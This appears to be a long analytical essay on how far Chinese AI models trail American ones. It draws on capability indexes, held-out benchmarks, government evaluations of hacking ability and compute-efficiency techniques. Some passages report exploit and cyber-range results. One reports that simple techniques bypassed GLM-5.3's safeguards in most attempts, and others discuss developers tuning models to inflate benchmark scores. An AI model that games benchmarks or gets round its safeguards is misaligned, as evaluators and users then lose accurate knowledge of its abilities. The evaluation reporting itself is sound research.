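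The trend lines give longer lags than the nearest models do because K3 was better than expected from earlier Chinese releases. scaling01 left open whether K3 was a lucky exception or the start of a new trend.

The forward-looking figures are longer still, partly because the Chinese trend is less steep than the American one and partly because the target is more ambitious. scaling01 asked when Chinese models would reach an ECI of 161, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview. The Chinese trend line reaches that score on 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's line is steeper and reaches it on 23 December 2026.

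scaling01 counts these months from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April. By March 2027 that will be eleven months, but someone asking on the day of K3's release how long China still needed would have got an answer of less than eight.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 6.5 months after Mythos Preview and two weeks before the earliest date in scaling01's forecast for Moonshot. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. This is only an early check on the forecast, which was for the ECI, because Epoch's ECI table of 1 September predates K3.1 Pro.

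The American models have moved on in the meantime. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, about 9 and 7 points above K3. By November Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Measuring the gap still involves judgement. thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six, which is close to the ECI results. thezvi also thought K3 was further behind in pre-training than in post-training.

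### Epoch's averages

The claim that China is seven months behind comes from Epoch AI, which calculated the lag for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model so far and found the last time the best American model was no more than one ECI point better. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, then 14 months old.

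Averaging the lag over every day gives a higher figure than measuring it only on release days, because the lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, for example, so K3's average lag over that period was about 50 days longer than its lag on the first day. The choice of method could account for most of the difference between Epoch's seven months and K3's 4.9, so the two figures don't show that the gap shrank by two months.

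Epoch AI found a shorter average lag of four months for open-weight models between January and late May 2026, with a gap of 8 points in scores. It used a more forgiving rule for this estimate. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. That figure fits the scores better, since the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise by 8 points.

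In an earlier study, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. That period overlaps almost completely with the one used for the seven-month Chinese lag, but both figures can be right because the best open models for much of that time were Meta's. Since then, the best open models have mostly been Chinese, so the two lags are now more alike. Even so, a headline comparing "seven months" in one year with "four months" in the next is probably comparing different models, different rules, or both.

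### Why percentages mislead

The 2.7% American lead in Stanford's 2026 AI Index comes from ratings based on which of two answers users prefer. The best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

Dividing one rating by another is meaningless, because only the difference between ratings predicts what users will choose. The formula is the one that gave GPT-4 Turbo its 68% against Yi:

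1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The ratings imply that users will prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change that prediction, but it would shrink the percentage gap between the ratings from 2.7% to 1.6%.

A 56% preference is a small lead, so Stanford's description of the gap as "effectively closed" is defensible for what users notice in a chat. But The Decoder described K3 as beating Fable 5 by a wide margin in front-end coding, where its 48-point lead was equivalent to a 57% preference, which is almost the same advantage.

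The same problem affects the ECI. Fable 5's score of 162.5 is only about 3% higher than K3's 157.3, yet K3 was about five months behind. By Epoch's rough conversion, a 5-point difference means that Fable 5 could handle tasks twice as long as K3 could.

Scores that are true percentages, such as the share of questions a model gets right, have a different flaw. As scores approach 100%, the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in score. In the one-parameter formula, a model needs about as much extra ability to go from 95% to 98% as to go from 50% to 73%. Two models that score 3 points apart on an easy test may therefore differ greatly in ability.

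Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of about 3%, from the autumn of 2026, is hard to interpret for these reasons. The percentage also depends on the index and the date. In early December, the Chinese model K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, 8% behind Fable 5.2's 368. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a gap of 5% on the same company's Intelligence Index at K3.1 Pro's release in October, when it scored 55 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

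### Unreleased models and the choice of date

All of the lags so far use public release dates, but developers finish their models earlier. If the aim is to compare what the developers themselves have, the lag needs a correction:

gap between finished models = gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

American companies can take months to release a model after training it. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos Preview's training and the public release of Fable 5, if Anthropic finished the training in mid-February. Companies spend some of this time on safety tests. scaling01 thinks that American companies test more thoroughly than Chinese ones and that this could add a month to the true gap.

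Legal uncertainty may also delay releases. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in the summer of 2026 because they were unsure of the law on releasing models that could help with hacking or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The Chinese delay is unknown. If Moonshot also waited four months before releasing K3, the two delays would cancel out and the gap between releases would be correct.

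Mythos Preview is a good test of how much hidden models matter. Anthropic's employees got a version on 24 February, more than three months before the public got Fable 5. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview on its own variant of the ECI, and scaling01 converted the result to about 161 on Epoch's scale, with a range of 158 to 166.

Including Mythos Preview barely changes K3's lag on the ECI. Counting it from 24 February would raise the lower limit only from 4.4 months to 4.7, because GPT-5.4 Pro, which is also better than K3, became publicly available on 5 March.

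The effect is much larger on Artificial Analysis' index, where K3 was just below Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high as Fable 5, Anthropic had a better model than K3 at least 100 days before K3 came out, which raises the minimum lag from 1.2 months to 3.3. Counting from February raises it to 4.7, though the February version may not have been as good as the April one. So Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview may explain much of the disagreement between the two indexes. But this adjustment accounts for use before public release only on the American side. If Moonshot's staff had been using K3 since the spring, 3.3 months is too long.

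Hidden models matter most when a Chinese model is close to the best public American one, which is also when people are most likely to claim that China has caught up.

The best date to use depends on the purpose. Release dates are fine for comparing products, since a business can only buy what is on sale. A government worried about cyberattacks should care about what a developer can do internally. For anyone who wants to run a model on their own machines, the relevant date is when the weights are released.

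Raschka's calculation for K3.1 Pro shows how much the lag depends on the date chosen, even for one model on one scale. He used the Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1, which had come out on 1 September. Its lag was 52 days when Moonshot first offered it on 23 October, 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days on 3 December. The lag kept growing because Moonshot had not yet released anything better.

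Three months is the most recent figure, but it is probably at the low end. Raschka compares only public models, and points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The Progress Index also gives shorter lags than the ECI. When K3's weights came out, it was 95 days behind by Raschka's method and about 159 days behind on the ECI. If the same difference applies to K3.1 Pro, it was about five months behind on the ECI at the start of December.

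## Checking the result against tests the developers could not prepare for

Many of the tests used to calculate these lags are public, so developers can read the questions before they train a model. A high score may therefore overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar work, and the calculated lag may be too short. Chinese models have generally been further behind on *held-out* tests, whose questions are secret.

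### How a public test loses its value

The simplest problem is *contamination*, where test questions get into the training data. This often happens by accident, because developers train on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions with their answers. The model can then reproduce an answer instead of working it out.

Scale AI, an American data company, measured the effect by writing GSM1K, a set of new school mathematics problems that match the format and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, by up to about 8 percentage points, according to 网易's *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026). The article, which argues that American rankings misjudge Chinese AI, also explains why OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. OpenAI's audit found that many of the problems had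 faulty grading and that leading models could more or less recite the human programmers' solutions, so contamination affects American models too.

A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without training it on the benchmark's questions, by training it on very similar tasks or by keeping whichever version scores best. This gives the model a skill, but perhaps a narrow one. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected that Kimi K3 had been tuned this way, saying its "brittleness" reminded him of "benchmaxxing". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot. Secret questions prevent contamination but only partly prevent tuning, because a developer who knows what kind of puzzle to expect can still train the model on similar ones.

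Open-weight models take longer to catch up with closed models on private tests than on public ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold, such as 50% on some test, and the first open-weight model passing it. DeepSeek's R1, for example, passed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. Shortly after DeepSeek V4 came out in the spring of 2026, the lag was four to six months on nine public tests and eight to ten months on eight private ones. The results for Chinese open-weight models alone are almost the same from mid-2024 onwards.

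The private figure is probably somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other hosting companies, whose versions of the models sometimes work less well. Some of the tests are also not fully private for American companies. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles pass through a company's servers whenever its closed model takes the test. In addition, all three reasoning tests are private, so part of the gap may arise because open models are weaker at reasoning than at other subjects.

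The gap on both kinds of test was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown by spring 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Cloutier and colleagues' finding that open models have caught up faster in each cycle, although it predates Kimi K3.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two of them were held out. In PortBench, which CAISI built itself, a model gets a command-line tool written in one programming language and has to rewrite it in another. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from a few examples, and CAISI used a set that only a few outsiders may have seen. CAISI (2026) compared V4 with three American models:

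| Subject | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
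| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All subjects | Points | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and at most 6 points behind in science. On ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking test it was 33 to 39 points behind. (CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.)

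The mathematics results are weak evidence of equal ability. All three tests use problems at the level of high-school competitions, and even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scores at least 90% on each. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, even the later Kimi K3 scored about 50 points below the best American models.

CAISI combined the results using the one-parameter form of item response theory, with equal weight for each of the five subjects. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4, so the ratio between their odds is:

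10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14

If GPT-5.5 solves a particular task 80% of the time, its odds of solving it are 4 to 1. V4's odds are 14 times lower, about 0.28 to 1, so it solves the same task about 22% of the time.

The factor of 14 describes individual tasks of middling difficulty, where the better model makes the most difference. It does not mean that V4's average on a whole test will fall from 80% to 22%. Any test also contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can, and these pull the two averages together. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's overall odds were only about 4.5 times V4's.

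CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. But on the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 was roughly as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4, which means Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task were about three times as high.

V4 was only 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the questions are public, but 34 points behind on PortBench, where they are secret. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on the public tests, but GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the secret one. Either both models were trained on the public tests, or PortBench is better at telling strong models from middling ones. DeepSeek could have produced its flattering comparison just by reporting tests on which the differences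 between models are small.

### CAISI's other evaluations

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of R1. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out two months later, and CAISI found it only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 93% on one of the mathematics tests, slightly more than GPT-5, but 56% on SWE-bench Verified, against 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Claude Opus 4. On Cybench, a hacking test, it scored 40%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 74%. Kimi had matched GPT-5 on some published tests, but CAISI's results were much less favourable in software engineering and hacking, the two subjects where agents matter most.

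The next full evaluation after V4's, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found Zhipu's model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 six months behind at its release in June. Zhipu had described the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below both Opus 4.8 (61%) and the older Opus 4.6 (60%).

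The drop in the estimated lag from eight months in April to six in June is weak evidence of rapid progress. GLM-5.2 and V4 took eight of the same tests and scored within about two points of each other on seven, including PortBench, where GLM-5.2 did slightly worse. GLM-5.2's only clear advantage was on the hacking test, where it scored 39% against V4's 32%. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, from the results it reported. These small differences were enough to change the matching American model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which is four months newer. The evaluations therefore can't support an estimate much more precise than "six to eight months".

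CAISI's later reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were only about hacking, so they do not update the overall lag.

### Objections to CAISI as a judge

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI is also the American AI industry's main point of contact in the government. CAISI published its V3.1 report with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

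CAISI responds that it committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not choose the ones that V4 would do badly on. (One chart in the V4 report shows only tests on which V4 trails, but the overall score also includes the others.) It ran V4 on servers it rented itself, which avoids the problem of unreliable hosting companies, and used the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check that it had set the model up properly, it also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

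A list of tests chosen in advance can still favour one side. CAISI built two of the three tests on which V4 was furthest behind, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. But the third, ARC-AGI-2, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, and V4 was almost as far behind on it. Epoch AI, a private group, put V4 slightly further behind than CAISI did. So bias is unlikely to be the main reason for the eight-month figure.

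A stronger objection to using that figure for China as a whole is that V4 may not be the best Chinese model. CAISI said only that it was the most capable one it had evaluated, and Kimi K2.6 was closer to the frontier on Epoch's index.

PortBench raises a different problem. Its questions are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether its tasks are fair or its grading is correct. CAISI's set-up may also affect the scores. CAISI gives every model the same simple agent program and a limited number of tokens, and it acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' for reasons like these. Testing every model the same way makes the models comparable, but a developer could reasonably object that its model would do better with software designed for it.

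CAISI's cost comparison is also open to dispute because it depends heavily on the choice of American model. CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. That is a small advantage for a company known for its low prices. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead compared V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, which has similar hacking ability, and found that V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50, about 45 times as much.

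CAISI says it excluded American models that were significantly worse than V4 on public tests or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That model scored 749 points to V4's 800, close enough for a fair comparison. It is also the more useful comparison for a buyer, who has no reason to pay for Opus if a cheaper American model is good enough. But it is little help in judging whether DeepSeek can offer an ability more cheaply than the first American company to have it. The British figures are more informative on that question.

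The choice of tests can favour a country even when nobody intends it to. The Vals Index, an American ranking of how well models do professional work, weights its subjects by their share of the US economy, giving finance 52.3%, coding 36.6%, law 7.8% and tax 3.3%. 网易 points out that one of the index's finance questions is about an American health insurer and depends on American insurance rules, so translating it into Chinese would not make it relevant to a Chinese firm. The index also gives no separate weight to manufacturing, which makes up 26.6% of China's economy and 10.5% of America's.

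A Chinese alternative, the Chinese Knowledge Work Intelligence Index (CKII), ranks some models differently. In early December 2026, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 61.7% to 60.9% on the Vals Index. On CKII, Kimi led by 49.9 to 44.6. The company behind CKII has a commercial interest in the index because it runs a network of experts who write tasks and evaluate models for AI developers.

The reversal has no bearing on how far China is behind the United States, because it is between two Chinese models and the difference on the Vals Index was under one point. But the article's argument is relevant to that question, because the size of a lag can depend on whose exams the model takes, as with Yi-34B and its Chinese exam results. None of CAISI's nine tests would be much help to a Chinese company choosing a model to read Chinese contracts.

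### Hacking ability

Governments pay particular attention to hacking, because a model that can break into networks by itself would be useful for espionage and war. Official testers have also tracked Chinese models' progress in hacking more closely than in any other skill.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. The institute had found a lag of six to ten months in tests of models from January to September 2025. The two recent models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese.

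The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, at four difficulty levels from novice to expert. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The Chinese models did worse on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4 and was not a frontier model for hacking even then. UK AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

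The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. That would make the true lag shorter.

Four to seven months is a long time in this field. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that frontier models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the best open one if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long if it is seven (2^(4/4.7) and 2^(7/4.7)). The real ratio in June was probably higher, because two American models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded this trend. UK AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would match that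 jump.

#### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the first test of this. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot announced the model. It found K3 well ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the leading American models.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness. The gap was widest at the most serious level, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that level for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

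The other test was a cyber range modelled on a company network, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

Even one success out of ten matters, because an attacker can try repeatedly. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure there was a way through.

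K3's overall hacking score is less certain than other models' because the institutes calculated it from ExploitBench alone, but outside testing supports their ranking. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the AI security firm Irregular found K3 much more reliable in long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. On a harder set of challenges from the firm, K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

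The institutes tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. The public versions of those models block many hacking requests, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. So the tests show an American lead in what the companies have built, but the most useful model for an attacker without special access could still be a Chinese one.

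#### GLM-5.3

By Zhipu's own figures, the large gap in July had narrowed by mid-August, when the company released GLM-5.3. Zhipu reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). It also reported 84.5% on CyberGym, another test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

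| Model | Released in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54% | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April (restricted) | 57% | CAISI |
| Leading American models (average) | By July | 76% | UK AISI and CAISI |

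Differences of a few points in this table mean little, because the evaluators did not all use the same set-up. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21% in an earlier CAISI run. But if Zhipu's figure is roughly right, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it. That would mean Chinese developers largely matched the jump that UK AISI was unsure they could match, in about the time its earlier estimate of the lag suggested.

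Several outside evaluators have supported Zhipu's claim of a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking in September.

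Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and write that both have strong abilities to build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic has a commercial reason to play down a Chinese rival, which makes this comparison more credible. But it also has a reason to stress the danger, because it had argued for restricting such models, and Fasano and colleagues criticise Zhipu for weak safeguards in the same article. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

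GLM-5.3 still trailed the newest American models in tests by the firm Irregular. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Its CyberGym score is therefore a poor guide to its overall position, because a model can match Mythos 5 at finding flaws and still be much worse at completing an attack.

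#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for K3, even though Moonshot had removed attack material from K3.1 Pro's training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

K3.1 Pro's 81% comes from an internal Moonshot test of how well a model writes working exploits. K3 scored 33% on that test and 32% on ExploitBench, but similar scores for one model do not make the two tests equivalent. The 81% is therefore no evidence that K3.1 Pro has overtaken the American models that averaged 76% on ExploitBench. When Moonshot announced the score, nobody outside the company could check it, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot has since released the weights, so outside testers can now measure the model themselves.

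The comparison with K3 is more informative because Moonshot gave both models the same test. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro improved only from 56% to 61%, according to the Kimi launch post, but its hacking score rose by 48 points in three months, despite the missing material. Moonshot could evidently improve on K3's poor July results by training the same model further, so those results are now an outdated measure of China's lag in hacking.

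The stronger version that Moonshot kept back also complicates future comparisons, because outside evaluators can test only the weaker models that the company releases. Until now, a low hacking score for a Chinese model has usually meant that the developer could not do better, but this is no longer true of Moonshot.

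## Explaining how Chinese labs come close with less computing power

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending keeps growing fourfold a year, a Chinese lab that triples its budget every year would still fall further behind.

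Not every Chinese developer has a tenfold handicap, since MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, and Alibaba and ByteDance can afford much more computing power. But Epoch's estimates show a similar gap between DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's o1, which took perhaps 4 × 10²⁵, although the o1 figure is a guess.

A trick that saves computing power narrows this gap only if it helps the labs with few chips more than the labs with many. If everyone can train the same model with half the computing power, a lab with ten times as much still has ten times as much. But a lab can come within a few months of the frontier without overcoming its whole handicap, because reaching a level that another lab has already reached is easier than getting there first.

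### Designs that need less arithmetic and memory

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called *experts*. For each token, a *router* scores these experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. One further expert processes every token. The model skips the other 248, so it can store a lot of knowledge while doing much less arithmetic per token than if it used every expert.

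The saving in computing power is large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has no experts, so it uses all of its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which the usual rule of thumb puts at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, scored higher on Epoch's index and took less than a tenth as many operations to train.

Kimi K3 takes the idea further, with 16 of its 896 experts active at a time, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The article estimates that 50 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active, which is 1.8%, the same as the share of experts. That estimate is probably too low, because every token also passes through parts of the network that all tokens share. K3.1 Pro, built on the same network, has about 104 billion active parameters.

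The chips must still hold all the experts. Because the experts sit on different chips, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, which creates traffic between chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's next generation, describes how to keep chips calculating while data is in transit.

*Attention*, the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it, also needs a lot of memory for long texts. For every token it processes, the model stores a *key*, which helps determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a *value*, which holds the information it contributes to them. This store, the *KV cache*, grows with the length of the text. With conventional attention, V3 would have to store 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers (a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of 128 attention heads). At two bytes per number, a text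 of 100,000 tokens would fill about 400 gigabytes.

V3 instead stores one compressed summary of 576 numbers per layer, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values. The same text then takes 7 gigabytes of memory. Most rival models save some memory by sharing keys and values between heads, so V3's advantage over them is much smaller than in this comparison.

DeepSeek V4 also cuts the number of entries. Its *compressed sparse attention* merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, and for each new token the model looks up only the merged entries that seem most relevant. Other layers use *heavily compressed attention*, which merges many more tokens into each entry, leaving so few entries that the model can read all of them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer version of the sparse method, which DeepSeek uses in 38 of that model's 40 layers to make long agent tasks cheaper to run.

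Moonshot took a different approach with K3, in which three out of four attention layers have a fixed-size memory and overwrite old information as they process text. So these layers need no more memory for a long text than for a short one. In an experimental model from 2025, this design cut memory use by up to 75%, as expected if only every fourth layer has a cache that grows with the text. The model also generated text up to six times as fast with inputs of a million tokens.

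Developers can also save computing power by using shorter numbers. An H100 can perform twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but rounding errors can build up and spoil a long training run. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in 8 bits and kept the more sensitive steps at higher precision. For V4 it added a stage of training with some numbers rounded to 4 bits, so that the model would learn to tolerate the rounding. At 4 bits per parameter, a model as large as MiniMax M4 would fit on 10 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips instead of 20.

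All of this lowers the cost of Chinese models, but it is a weaker explanation of why they are close to American ones, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their designs and any American lab can adopt them. Moonshot says that a new design and better data made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. American labs publish much less, so outsiders don't know whether those labs made similar gains over the same period.

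Epoch AI suggests that scarcity could help by giving a lab with few chips more reason to risk an unusual design, whereas a lab planning an enormous training run may stick to what has worked before. But testing designs also takes chips. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), some innovations require training large models, and others, such as better ways of dividing work between chips, need little total computation but many chips at once.

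Some improvements are also worth more to labs that train larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced, and at 10¹⁷ it was 28 times as efficient. If most improvements behave like this, new ideas will tend to widen the gap.

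### What the $5.6 million covered

The best-known evidence for Chinese efficiency is the claim that DeepSeek trained a leading model for $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the calculation:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour ≈ $5.6 million

The chips were 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The $2 per GPU hour is an assumed rental price.

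The figure is plausible. Performing V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million chip-hours requires about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, an ordinary speed equal to 35% of the H100's maximum with 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit arithmetic may have made up for the slow links between chips, but V3 took little computing power to train mainly because it has so few active parameters.

DeepSeek said in the same report that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. The figure is the cost of V3, though people often attribute it to R1. American security agencies call it misleading because it also omits the cost of data DeepSeek allegedly extracted from American models.

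It is therefore a mistake to compare the $5.6 million with an American company's annual budget; a fairer comparison is with another final run. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months after V3, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). V3 was several times cheaper, but also weaker.

### The follower's advantage

Training a model of a given ability takes less computing power every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% range, five to 14 months). The later *Rosetta Stone* paper, on which Epoch based its index, puts the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year.

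A lab that matches an American model seven months later can use whatever has been learned in the meantime. At the slower rate, it needs 1.8 times less computing power than the American lab did (2^(7/8)), and at the faster rate, 2.8 times less (6^(7/12)). The computing power needed would take 27 months to fall tenfold at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster. This decline therefore explains a good part, but not all, of how a lab with a tenth of the computing power can be seven months behind.

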